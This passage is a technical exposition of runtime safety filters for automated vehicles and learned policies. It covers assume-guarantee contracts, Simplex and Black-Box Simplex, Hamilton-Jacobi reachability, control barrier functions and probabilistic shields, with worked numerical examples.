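Engineers who assemble systems from separately built parts have a general way of writing such assumptions down. In an assume-guarantee contract, as Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues set it out in *Contracts for System Design* (2018), each component has a set E of behaviours of its surroundings that it may rely on and a set G of behaviours that it promises. A component with possible behaviours M meets its contract if

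M ∩ E ⊆ G

The component's result is guaranteed to lie within G as long as the surroundings stay within E, but there is no guarantee outside E. For example, under the rule for following distances, the ego vehicle is guaranteed not to hit the front car, provided that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B.

Contracts are more useful when every agent has one, because one agent's guarantee can then serve as another's assumption. Each car is then safe only if the others meet their guarantees, which in turn depend on it. Induction over time resolves this apparent circularity if each car's next action depends only on what the others have done so far. The guarantees must also be compatible. Under the rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car can calculate an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and obey the lowest. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another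 approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

A contract is the least cautious choice because it can rely on active help from other agents. Suppose two automated cars are linked by radio, and their contract limits the front car's braking to 5 m/s². The rear car can then follow at 25.4 metres instead of 40.4. But if a child runs into the road, the front car may have to exceed that limit to avoid hitting the child. A sensible contract would allow harder braking in emergencies, and the rear car would then have to leave room for it again, unless a warning reached it early enough.

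Rules for merging assume that human drivers cooperate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car that changes lanes only if everyone else could continue undisturbed, and they conclude that it would block traffic. UN Regulation No. 157 instead lets the ego vehicle move in front of a faster car if that car, by braking at no more than 3 m/s² from 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, can stay behind by at least the distance the ego vehicle travels in one second. With the ego vehicle at 20 m/s and the other car at 30 m/s, the initial gap must be about 40.7 metres: 4 metres closed before braking, 16.7 closed during braking, and 20 remaining. If the other driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, and the ego vehicle stays at 20 m/s, the gap is gone in about four seconds. Relying on cooperation helps to solve the freezing problem that Trautman and Krause described, but it makes safety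 depend on the other driver's attention as well.

### The argument over reasonable limits

There is a strong practical case for assuming reasonable limits on what other drivers will do. A car that allowed for everything could not drive, so its caution would protect nobody. Explicit limits also make duties clear, so after a crash an investigator can check whether each party kept its distance and responded in time. A designer who states no limits still makes assumptions about other drivers, but nobody else can inspect them.

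Critics object that the limits exclude real risk from the claim. Lowering the assumed braking of the front car from 8 to 5 m/s² shortens the required gap by 15 metres, yet the proof still gives zero collisions under its assumption. Stops between 5 and 8 m/s² are no longer covered by the proof, and any failures they cause now count towards P(F and not A). Koopman and colleagues add that the ego vehicle's side of the formula is uncertain too, since friction and slope can change during braking. Allowing for the worst combination can make the car much less able to drive normally, and in some situations no guarantee is possible.

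How authorities classify crashes can hide risk in the same way. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the UN requirements, on the grounds that automated vehicles do not cause all their collisions and cannot avoid some, such as those with people who appear suddenly. As with any fault-based claim, an estimate of residual failure probability still has to count these collisions.

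The critics' arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that designers should always choose wider limits. In the earlier illustration, lead cars that braked harder than the filter's limit of 5 m/s² accounted for ten failures per million hours. Suppose that a limit of 8 m/s² makes violations a hundred times rarer, at one in 100,000 hours. Suppose also that most of the remaining violations involve a front car that has hit something, so that half of them end in contact instead of one in a hundred. The 99 percent drop in violations would then only halve the failures, to five per million hours, and the lane would lose a third of its capacity.

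## Building the filter and proving what it guarantees

Once the designer has specified what other agents may do, the filter must find actions that stay safe against all of it. The main designs differ in how much they compute in advance and how much while driving, but one proof covers them all. The examples below mostly reuse the earlier figures, in which both cars travel at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second, and the lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

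### Simplex and the moment of handover

In the Simplex architecture, the learned policy drives until a decision module switches to a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. The hard part is deciding when to switch. One popular rule can switch too late: it simulates the policy a short way ahead and switches if the simulation ends in a crash. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples to this rule. Suppose a policy that never brakes is driving at a wall at 20 m/s, and the module simulates one second ahead. It first predicts a crash when the car is 20 metres from the wall, but the car needs 40 metres to stop, even if the brakes take effect at once.

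The module therefore has to switch to the fallback before the car leaves the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback is certain to keep the car safe. Engineers compute this set by supposing that the other driver brakes as hard as the behaviour assumption permits. With both cars at 20 m/s, the set contains every state with a gap above 25 metres.

If the vehicle's motion and its limits are linear, engineers can compute the fallback and the switching rule together by solving a standard convex problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that nonlinear systems have no such direct method, which has limited the use of Simplex. The switching rule can also be too cautious. If the fallback can only brake, the module takes over while there is still room to stop, even though the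 policy might have been able to steer around the obstacle later.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: the other driver as an opponent

The largest safe set requires the best fallback. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes both by treating driving as a game against an opponent trying to cause a crash. Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered the study of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, showed how to analyze them by asking how close a pursuer gets to an evader instead of whether the pursuer catches it.

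Let g(x) be the margin to failure in state x, such as the gap to the lead car. The computation works backwards from a final step H:

V_H(x) = g(x)

**V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }**

For each action u of the ego vehicle, the opponent picks the response d that leads to the worst next state. The ego vehicle picks the action whose worst case is best. The outer minimum keeps the smallest margin along the way. After enough steps the values usually stop changing, and V(x) is then the smallest margin that will occur if both sides play perfectly. The safe set contains the states where V(x) is at least zero. If the lead car is 30 metres ahead and needs 25 metres to stop, and the ego vehicle needs 50, V is 30 + 25 − 50 = 5 metres.

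During driving, the filter allows the policy's action if V stays at or above zero for every permitted response. Otherwise, it applies the best action from the game. No other filter can allow more actions without giving up the guarantee.

Computing V on a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values per variable, a grid for one gap and two speeds has a million points, and a grid for six variables has a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. The ego vehicle and three other cars in a single lane already need seven (three gaps and four speeds), even without steering. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate V, but errors in the network then count as faults in the filter itself.

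### Control barrier functions: braking before the boundary

A filter that steps in only at the boundary of the safe set can alternate rapidly between the policy and full braking, which engineers call chattering. Control barrier functions avoid this by slowing the approach to the boundary. The designer chooses a function h that is at least zero exactly on a safe set, and limits how fast it may fall:

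**ḣ(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h(x)) for every permitted d**

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary but prevents it from falling at the boundary, so the state cannot leave the set.

For the lead car, leaving out the half-second delay, a suitable function is

h = gap − v²/(2b) + v_f²/(2B)

where v and v_f are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the lead car, b = 5 m/s² is the ego vehicle's braking and B = 8 m/s² is the limit on the lead car's. This is the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a stop at those rates. If the ego vehicle accelerates at a and the lead car at a_f, then

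ḣ = v_f − v − va/b + v_f·a_f/B

The lead driver's choice appears only in the last term. In the worst permitted case a_f = −B, so that term equals −v_f and cancels the first one. The condition becomes

**a ≤ b(α(h)/v − 1)**

With α(h) = h and both cars at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate at a gap of 35 metres. At 25 metres it must brake at no less than 2.5 m/s², and at 15 metres it must brake at the full 5 m/s². These limits apply even while the lead car holds its speed.

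At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the inequality above and the limits of the brakes and steering

With braking alone, the filter caps the policy's acceleration. If the limit is −2.5 m/s², the filter replaces a command to accelerate with −2.5 m/s² but leaves a command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. If the filter can also steer and the vehicle's motion depends linearly on the action, choosing the action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

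Hess and colleagues simulated a car approaching an obstacle at 6 m/s under a policy that never brakes. A switching filter brakes at the full 5 m/s² from 3.6 metres away, while a barrier filter with α(h) = 2h brakes more gently, starting 6.6 metres away. The limits of 8 and 55 percent per step in Borquez and Fisac's racing experiment play the same role as α.

For most vehicles, nobody has a simple formula for h. Software can search for a polynomial h if the equations of motion are polynomial, and functions designed by hand tend to give a needlessly small safe set. The V of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can serve as h where it is smooth, but it takes just as much computation as before. Designers also have to include the other agent explicitly, because the standard inequality sets d to zero. In the example, that would mean assuming the lead car holds its speed, and the filter would then require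 no braking at 15 metres.

### Predictive filters: a stopping plan in reserve

A predictive filter searches for a safe plan at every step, so it doesn't need a large safe set computed in advance. In the version that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed for reinforcement learning, the filter looks for N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that

- keep u₀ as close as possible to the policy's action
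- keep every predicted state and action within its limits
- end in a terminal safe set, where a simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on

For a car, the terminal set can be a standstill. The filter applies u₀ and searches again at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it plans over only the steps left in the old one. This shorter problem always has a solution, because the rest of the old plan is still valid.

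The plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. Hess and colleagues used 30 steps of 0.05 seconds in their example. A car braking at 5 m/s² can stop within those 1.5 seconds only if it starts at 7.5 m/s or less. From 20 m/s it would need 80 steps.

At each future time t, the planned position must lie outside the other agents' reachable set R(t). The online verification by Pek and colleagues takes a similar approach. If the ego vehicle's own motion is uncertain, the designer tightens the limits more for later steps of the plan, since errors accumulate. For realistic vehicles, the optimisation is nonlinear and its computing time is hard to bound, which is a good reason to keep the old plan as a fallback.

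A fixed plan is more cautious than the solution to the game, because it has to work against every permitted behaviour without reacting to any of it. At a junction, for example, a fixed plan has to avoid both paths another car could take, while a fallback that can react might wait to see which way the car turns.

### The shared proof

Let D be the set of permitted responses by other agents. Call a state certified if it lies outside the failure set and the fallback, started there, avoids failure for every sequence of responses from D. The proof needs three conditions:

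1. The vehicle starts in a certified state.
2. The filter allows an action u in state x only if f(x, u, d) is certified for every d in D.
3. From a certified state, one step of the fallback leads to another certified state, for every d in D.

The third condition follows from the definition, because if the fallback could fail from the next state, it could already have failed from the present one.

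If the current state is certified, the next one is too. The second condition guarantees this when the policy's action passes the check, and the third guarantees it when the filter applies the fallback. A barrier or predictive filter may apply a modified action, but that action has to pass the same check as the policy's. By induction every state is certified, and no certified state is a failure.

Real monitors can't detect every certified state, which leaves a gap in the argument. Borquez and Fisac note that the general theorem by Hsu and colleagues implicitly assumes that an allowed action leads to states where the monitor would also accept the fallback. A predictive filter could violate this assumption by finding a plan at one step and none at the next, but keeping the old plan closes the gap.

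The proof requires only that the policy propose an action, so it holds whether the policy is a well-trained network, a random number generator or a program written to cause crashes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when they change the policy. A policy may fail to propose an action, for example because it is stuck in a loop. Mehmood and colleagues handle this by setting a time limit and a default command, and they suggest running the policy on separate hardware so that it can't crash the filter's computer.

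The policy can still affect how other people drive. If it cuts in aggressively, another driver may brake harder than D permits, and then the induction fails at that step. A bad policy can't raise P(F and A and W), but it can make violations of the behaviour assumption more common.

### A floor under safety, but not under performance

The proof shows that the filtered vehicle is at least as safe as the fallback would be from the states in which the fallback takes over. Those are the difficult states at the edge of the safe set. If the fallback takes over 25 metres behind the lead car, a good record of braking from 60 metres is little evidence that it will stop in time.

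With a robust guarantee, the failure probability is zero under the stated assumptions. Suppose instead that the fallback fails with probability at most δ each time it takes over, and that failures happen only after a takeover. If there are at most n takeovers in an hour, the hourly failure probability is at most nδ. For example, if δ is one in a million and n is 20, the bound is 20 in a million. A policy that needs the fallback more often has a weaker bound.

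The filter does not guarantee any minimum level of task performance. If the policy keeps steering towards the crash barrier, the car may brake to a stop and stay there. Mehmood and colleagues note that a decision module could achieve perfect safety by rejecting everything the policy proposes. They also prove that their filter never interferes when every action the policy proposes is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every such plan. Meeting these conditions does not make a bad policy better at its task.

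To guarantee performance, the designer needs a fallback that can do the task. Suppose a warehouse robot has a slow but reliable fallback that can deliver a parcel from anywhere in an empty building. The designer can add late delivery to the failure set, so the filter allows an action only if the fallback could still deliver on time. The same induction proves that the parcel arrives by the deadline. This rarely works on a public road, because other drivers can block the way without breaking the behaviour assumption.

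### Training a policy inside the filter

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that a filter need not limit how good a learned policy can become, contrary to what many researchers believed. They treat the filter as part of the environment and train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward alone. If training converges to the best policy for this filtered environment, that policy and the filter together perform as well as the best policy that never fails.

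A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so any safe way of driving remains available. It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the learner can't gain anything by proposing unsafe actions. The learner therefore chooses among the same safe behaviours as it would if the designer had built safety into the training. A more restrictive filter would remove some safe behaviours, and the policy could only become as good as the remaining ones allow.

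The theorem applies only once training has succeeded, so it gives no lower bound for a partly trained policy. It also assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, which may not hold if other drivers adapt to the ego vehicle's behavior.

The experiments used a simulated car in two tasks, one of them driving to a goal between fixed pillars. The car's sensors gave more than 40 readings, too many to compute a perfect filter, so Oh and colleagues trained an approximate fallback. When the filter simulated this fallback before each action and checked that the car could stop, there were no safety violations in five training runs per task. A filter that relied on a learned V had some violations, but fewer than two standard methods without a filter. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. The results support the theorem, but they don't show how well the approach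 works in traffic, because nothing except the car moved in these simulations.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the fallback while it runs

Verifying a fallback in advance is difficult if it is a neural network or solves an optimisation problem as it goes. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex accepts an unverified fallback and checks its plans at runtime:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The fallback extends this action into a sequence of commands.
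3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If disturbances are possible, it computes all the states they could lead to.
4. If the sequence is permanently safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, it carries out the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

A command sequence is "permanently safe" if the system stays safe while running it and then repeating its last command forever. The stored sequence always has this property, by the same induction as before, even if the policy and the fallback are both faulty. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues add in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that the system needs one permanently safe sequence to start with. This is much easier to provide than a fallback that works from every state. They also warn that the design is a poor fit where the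 check often runs out of time, because the machine then keeps falling back on old plans.

Miller and colleagues say Black-Box Simplex is safe only if the fallback can recover from every safe state. Mehmood and colleagues' proof doesn't require this, because the decision module rejects any command sequence that isn't permanently safe. But a computer can simulate only a finite period, so engineers need a separate argument that the system stays safe afterwards. For a car, the sequence can end with the car stopped. For simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues required that the final paths not cross.

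In one test, 12 robots started on a circle and each had to reach the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, where the limit was 1.7. With seven robots and uncertain sensor readings, computing the possible future positions took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

### Safe against each, unsafe against both

Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks consider one other aircraft at a time, so each F-16 ran them separately against every other. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. When Black-Box Simplex checked the plans of all three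 together, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. It also guided 15 aircraft through the circle in an unprogrammed, roundabout-like pattern, keeping them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The 175-foot pass is only suggestive evidence against pairwise avoidance. Nobody had proved the original system correct even for two aircraft, and the networks were designed for aircraft that turn at set rates, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. In a test with four aircraft, the same networks kept them more than 5,000 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex succeeded in a limited setting, where one module checked the commands for every aircraft and the simulation included no disturbances. An aircraft outside that module's control would have to be modeled as a disturbance, with a region of possible positions.

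Pairwise guarantees can conflict even if each is correct. Suppose the ego vehicle is 25 metres behind a lead car and 10 metres ahead of another car, and all three travel at 20 m/s.

- If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle must brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it.
- The driver behind takes a second to react to the ego vehicle's braking and then brakes at 5 m/s², covering 60 metres in all. To avoid being hit, the ego vehicle must take at least 50 metres to stop, so it can't brake harder than 4 m/s².

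The ego vehicle can meet either requirement alone, but no rate of braking meets both. In a barrier filter with both inequalities, the optimisation problem would have no solution. A filter designed for all three cars together would have acted earlier. With another car 10 metres behind, it would have kept at least 35 metres from the lead car, enough to stop by braking at 4 m/s². Computing this distance takes a larger model, and in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

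Pairwise checks are enough if the same fallback works against every agent. If one stopping plan avoids each of two cars, whatever that car does within its assumed limits, then it avoids both together, provided that neither car can push the other outside those limits. Pairwise checks can fail when each guarantee relies on a different manoeuvre, such as hard braking for the car in front and gentle braking for the one behind.

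Responsibility-Sensitive Safety resolves the conflict by making the driver behind responsible for the rear gap. The ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², and the car behind may hit it. If the behaviour assumption requires drivers behind to keep a safe distance, that collision counts toward P(F and not A).

### Auto GCAS: a filter in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the unconscious student's F-16 in 2016. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a company page apparently written around 2019, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. When the page was written, the system was running on more than 600 US Air Force F-16s. The US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

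Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths. If that is right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The crashes it has averted in service are firmer evidence, but they don't give a residual failure probability. That would also require the number of flight hours and the number of crashes with the system running.

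The system has limits. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that it depends on GPS as well as its terrain map. An error in either can make its prediction wrong, and there is little room for such errors because the system waits until the last instant to avoid interfering with the pilot. The pilot can also override it.

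Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem than a filter in traffic does, because the ground doesn't move and its designers need no assumptions about its behavior. A separate system, Auto ACAS, avoids other aircraft. Combining the two raises the problem of conflicting guarantees again, since a pull-up that clears a ridge could lead into the path of an aircraft above. The Air Force Research Laboratory described the combined system as still "near transition", while Auto GCAS alone has been in service since 2014.

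## Bounding failure when other agents behave randomly

If the designer knows the probability of each action the other agents might take, the filter can tolerate a small probability of failure and let the policy do more. The designer then has to bound P(F and A and W), which a robust guarantee would make zero. The calculations below assume these probabilities are known, although learning them from data is a hard problem.

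### A car, a pedestrian and a recursion

A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The ego vehicle chooses the actions, and the probabilities account for the behaviour of other agents.

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing on an icy road and can slow down but not stop in time. Each second, it either keeps its speed and covers two segments of road, or brakes and covers one. A pedestrian on the kerb steps into the road with probability 0.1 each second. A pedestrian in the road reaches the far side with probability 0.5 each second and is then out of danger. The car hits the pedestrian if it reaches the crossing in a second that ends with the pedestrian in the road.

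Let V(x) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state x. It equals 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere

**V(x) = min over u of Σ p(x′ | x, u) V(x′)**

where the sum runs over all possible next states x′. This resembles the recursion in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that it averages over the other agent's actions instead of taking the worst one. Working backwards from the crossing gives these values:

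| Segments left | Pedestrian | Risk if the car keeps its speed | Risk if it brakes | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on the kerb | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | in the road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | on the kerb | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 2 | in the road | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | on the kerb | 0.14 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 3 | in the road | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With two segments left and the pedestrian on the kerb, braking is more dangerous than driving on because it gives the pedestrian a second chance to step out. Braking carries a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, compared with 0.1 for driving on. If the pedestrian is already in the road, braking halves the risk. From three segments away with the pedestrian on the kerb, no policy or filter can reduce the risk below 0.115.

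Programs called probabilistic model checkers solve the same recursion for much larger models. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) shrank their models by at least ten orders of magnitude by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as which errands a robot still has to run.

### Shields that judge one action at a time

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allows an action only if the system can still avoid failure with certainty afterwards. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this shield guarantees both that every policy it guards is safe and that it never changes the actions of a policy that was already safe. But it treats a one-in-a-billion chance of failure like certain failure, so it may block almost everything, and on the icy road it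 would block every action.

Jansen and colleagues proposed the δ-shield as a more practical alternative. It compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one. Let r(x, u) be the probability of failure if the vehicle takes action u now and acts as safely as possible from then on, as in the two risk columns of the table. The shield allows u if

**δ · r(x, u) ≤ V(x)**

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. On the icy road, with two segments left, a shield with δ = 0.6 lets the car brake for a pedestrian on the kerb, since 0.6 × 0.14 is less than 0.1. It doesn't let the car keep its speed when the pedestrian is in the road, since 0.6 × 0.5 is more than 0.25. The shield always allows the safest action, so the car has at least one action available in every state.

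The weakness of this test is that it assumes the vehicle will act as safely as possible from then on. Heck and colleagues show this with an abstract example that could describe a car passing three junctions. At each of the first two, the car can wait for a clear gap with no risk, or pull out early and crash with probability 0.1. At the third, it has no choice and crashes with probability 0.1.

The lowest achievable risk is therefore 0.1. Pulling out early at the first junction and waiting at the second gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, which is less than 0.1. The numbers are the same at the second junction, so the shield allows pulling out early there too. A policy that pulls out early at both junctions crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, almost three times a limit of 0.1, even though the shield allowed each action.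 With twenty optional junctions instead of two, the crash probability would be 89 percent.

With a limit of 0.2, the car could pull out early once but not twice. Whether it may do so at the second junction depends on what it did at the first, and the δ-shield considers only the present state. (Heck and colleagues make this point with a limit of 0.1, but by their own figures even one early start breaks that limit.)

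### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Even a shield that remembers the past can't always provide both guarantees of the classical shield. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit on failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, in some systems no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it.

Their proof needs only a small example. Suppose a car goes down the left or the right road at random, with equal probability. On either road, the policy can drive cautiously and never crash, or recklessly and always crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5.

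A policy that is reckless on only one road, left or right, crashes with probability 0.5. It is safe, so the shield must not interfere with it. A policy that is reckless on both roads always crashes, so the shield must intervene on at least one of them. Suppose it intervenes on the left. There it observes a car about to drive recklessly, just as it would if the policy were reckless only on the left, so it would interfere with that safe policy too. The same argument applies on the right.

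A limit on the probability of failure applies across all the ways a drive could go, but a shield observes only the one that happens. This is not a problem when the limit is zero, because any risk of failure on any possible drive then exceeds it.

### Assumptions about the road not taken

The shields that Heck and colleagues propose differ in what they assume about the policy's behaviour in situations that did not arise.

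The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible off the observed path. It adds up the extra risk along that path, Σ P(xₖ)·[r(xₖ, uₖ) − V(xₖ)], where P(xₖ) is the probability of having reached xₖ by that path. It allows an action while the total stays within ν − V(x₀), where ν is the limit. In the example with three junctions and ν = 0.2, this allowance is 0.1. The first early start uses 0.09 of it. A second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the allowance, so the shield blocks it.

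The optimistic shield fails in the two-road example. The allowance is 0.5, and recklessness on the left road uses exactly 0.5, so the shield allows it. It allows recklessness on the right road for the same reason. As a result, the shield never blocks a policy that is reckless on both roads, and that policy always crashes. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the actions taken so far could have come from a safe policy.

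The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. At the junctions, the worst policy has a risk of 0.271, so the shield blocks risky actions until the worst-case risk is at most 0.2. It makes the car wait at the first junction, which lowers the worst-case risk to 0.19, and then lets it pull out early at the second. The pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but on the two roads it blocks every reckless action, which reduces the risk to zero when 0.5 was acceptable.

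A saturated shield meets the limit, but allowing any further policy would break it. For the two roads, one saturated shield allows recklessness only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one. To approximate one, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through recorded decisions one by one and add each decision if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because a fairly useless decision added early can use up the risk that the limit permits.

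The shield can also learn this way while in use, as long as it changes only between complete runs. If it changed during a run, it would approve reckless driving on whichever road the car took first, and the car would crash.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on three grid worlds and a power-management problem. These are the results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety:

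| Shield | Crash probability, limit 0.05 | Actions allowed | Crash probability, limit 0.2 | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.240 | 100% |
| Classical | 0 | 21% | 0 | 21% |
| δ-shield (additive) | 0.001 | 21% | 0.240 | 100% |
| Learned during use | 0.049 | 25% | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from recorded decisions | 0.050 | 26% | 0.200 | 66% |

The additive δ-shield limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk, rather than their ratio. Here it behaved almost like the classical shield at one setting and like no shield at the other. The pessimistic shield was as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield. The slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, which is fast enough for driving, but the largest model had 87,000 states, and a model of real traffic could be far larger.

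With the shield built from recorded decisions, the system crashed with probability 0.200, which equals the limit of 0.2. A good probabilistic shield gives the policy as much freedom as the limit permits, so an estimate of residual failure probability should use the full limit rather than assume the system will rarely come near it.

A shield can avoid the impossibility theorem if the policy provides more information about its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the policy to output a risk budget for each possible next state along with its action. On the two roads, a policy that would be reckless only on the left outputs 1 for the left and 0 for the right, which averages 0.5 and is acceptable. Recklessness on both would need an average of 1, so the shield can reject it before the road is chosen at random. They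 prove that, under mild conditions, every policy the shield admits is safe and a safe policy loses essentially none of its performance. However, this shield can't guard a policy that only proposes actions, whereas the filters in the earlier proofs could.

### Continuous motion and the supermartingale bound

When positions and speeds vary continuously, the recursion for V needs a grid, with the same practical limits as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Engineers can instead look for a function B, a kind of danger score, such that with the filter running

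- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every failure state
- from any other state, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + c

To turn this into a bound, freeze the system at the moment it fails. Each step raises the expected score by at most c, and a frozen system's score doesn't change, so after T steps the expected score is at most B(x₀) + cT. In every run that failed, the score is at least 1, and in every other run it is at least 0. The expected score is therefore at least as large as the probability of failure, which gives

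**P(failure within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT**

If c = 0, the score is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one, and the bound is B(x₀) for any length of time. If c > 0, *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) calls the score a c-martingale. That paper and *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) derive similar bounds from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever rises above a given level.

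A filter can enforce the third condition as it would a control barrier function condition, using an average instead of the worst case. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) derives such a controller for continuous time, with a user-specified upper bound on the probability of failure.

The lowest achievable risk V can serve as B. An additive δ-shield lets the expected value of V rise by at most δ per step, so the failure probability is at most V(x₀) + δT. At the three junctions, with δ = 0.09 and two optional risks, this bound is 0.1 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.28, just above the true failure probability of 0.271.

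### Why long exposure weakens the bound

Suppose B(x₀) = 10⁻⁴ and c = 10⁻⁶, and the filter acts ten times per second. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the bound is 0.0001 + 0.036, or about 3.6 percent, nearly all of it from c. After about 28 hours the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative. To guarantee at most one failure per million hours, the designer would need c below 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and a starting score below 10⁻⁶.

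*Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) gives an example in which the certified region shrinks as the number of steps N grows. The chance of exceeding a level Δ within N steps is less than ρ if the starting value is at most ρΔ − 17N/150. With Δ = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this allows starting values up to about 10 for very short runs, and none for runs longer than 88 steps.

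Part of this growth is real, since even a small constant risk eventually leads to a failure, but the rest comes from the method. The constant c has to cover the worst state, so the bound adds 10⁻⁶ for every step on an empty road even if the score rises that fast only in dense traffic. The bound also uses only the average effect of the random movements on the score. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* applies Freedman's inequality, which also uses limits on the size and variance of each change in the score and can give a tighter bound.

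Restarting the calculation every ten seconds doesn't help. With the same numbers, the bound for each window is 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002. Adding up the 360 windows in an hour gives 7.2 percent, twice the original figure, because each window counts the starting score again. This also assumes that the score is back at 0.0001 when each window begins.

The same problem affects shields that look only a short way ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that allows an action if the system can then keep the probability of failure over the next h steps at or below θ. To keep the computation manageable, the shield ignores the risk already taken, so θ doesn't limit the risk of a whole drive. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those nearly as safe as the safest one, so the risk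 may exceed θ even over the next h steps.

The simplest remedy is to divide the total allowed failure probability among the steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each of T steps a tolerance of ε/T, so the total is at most ε. For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour at ten steps per second, each step gets 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹. The method predicts motion with normal distributions, and an event that unlikely lies more than six standard deviations from the mean. Few people would trust a normal distribution to describe human behaviour that far out.

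### When the probabilities are uncertain

A designer may know only that the pedestrian on the icy road steps out with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 per second. A robust shield takes the worst value in the range at every step:

V(x) = min over u of max over p of Σ p(x′ | x, u) V(x′)

When the car is three segments away and the pedestrian is on the kerb, the lowest achievable risk rises from 0.115 to 0.21. With the most favourable value, it would be 0.06. If the limit is 0.1, the car's position is acceptable at a risk of 0.06 but not at 0.21.

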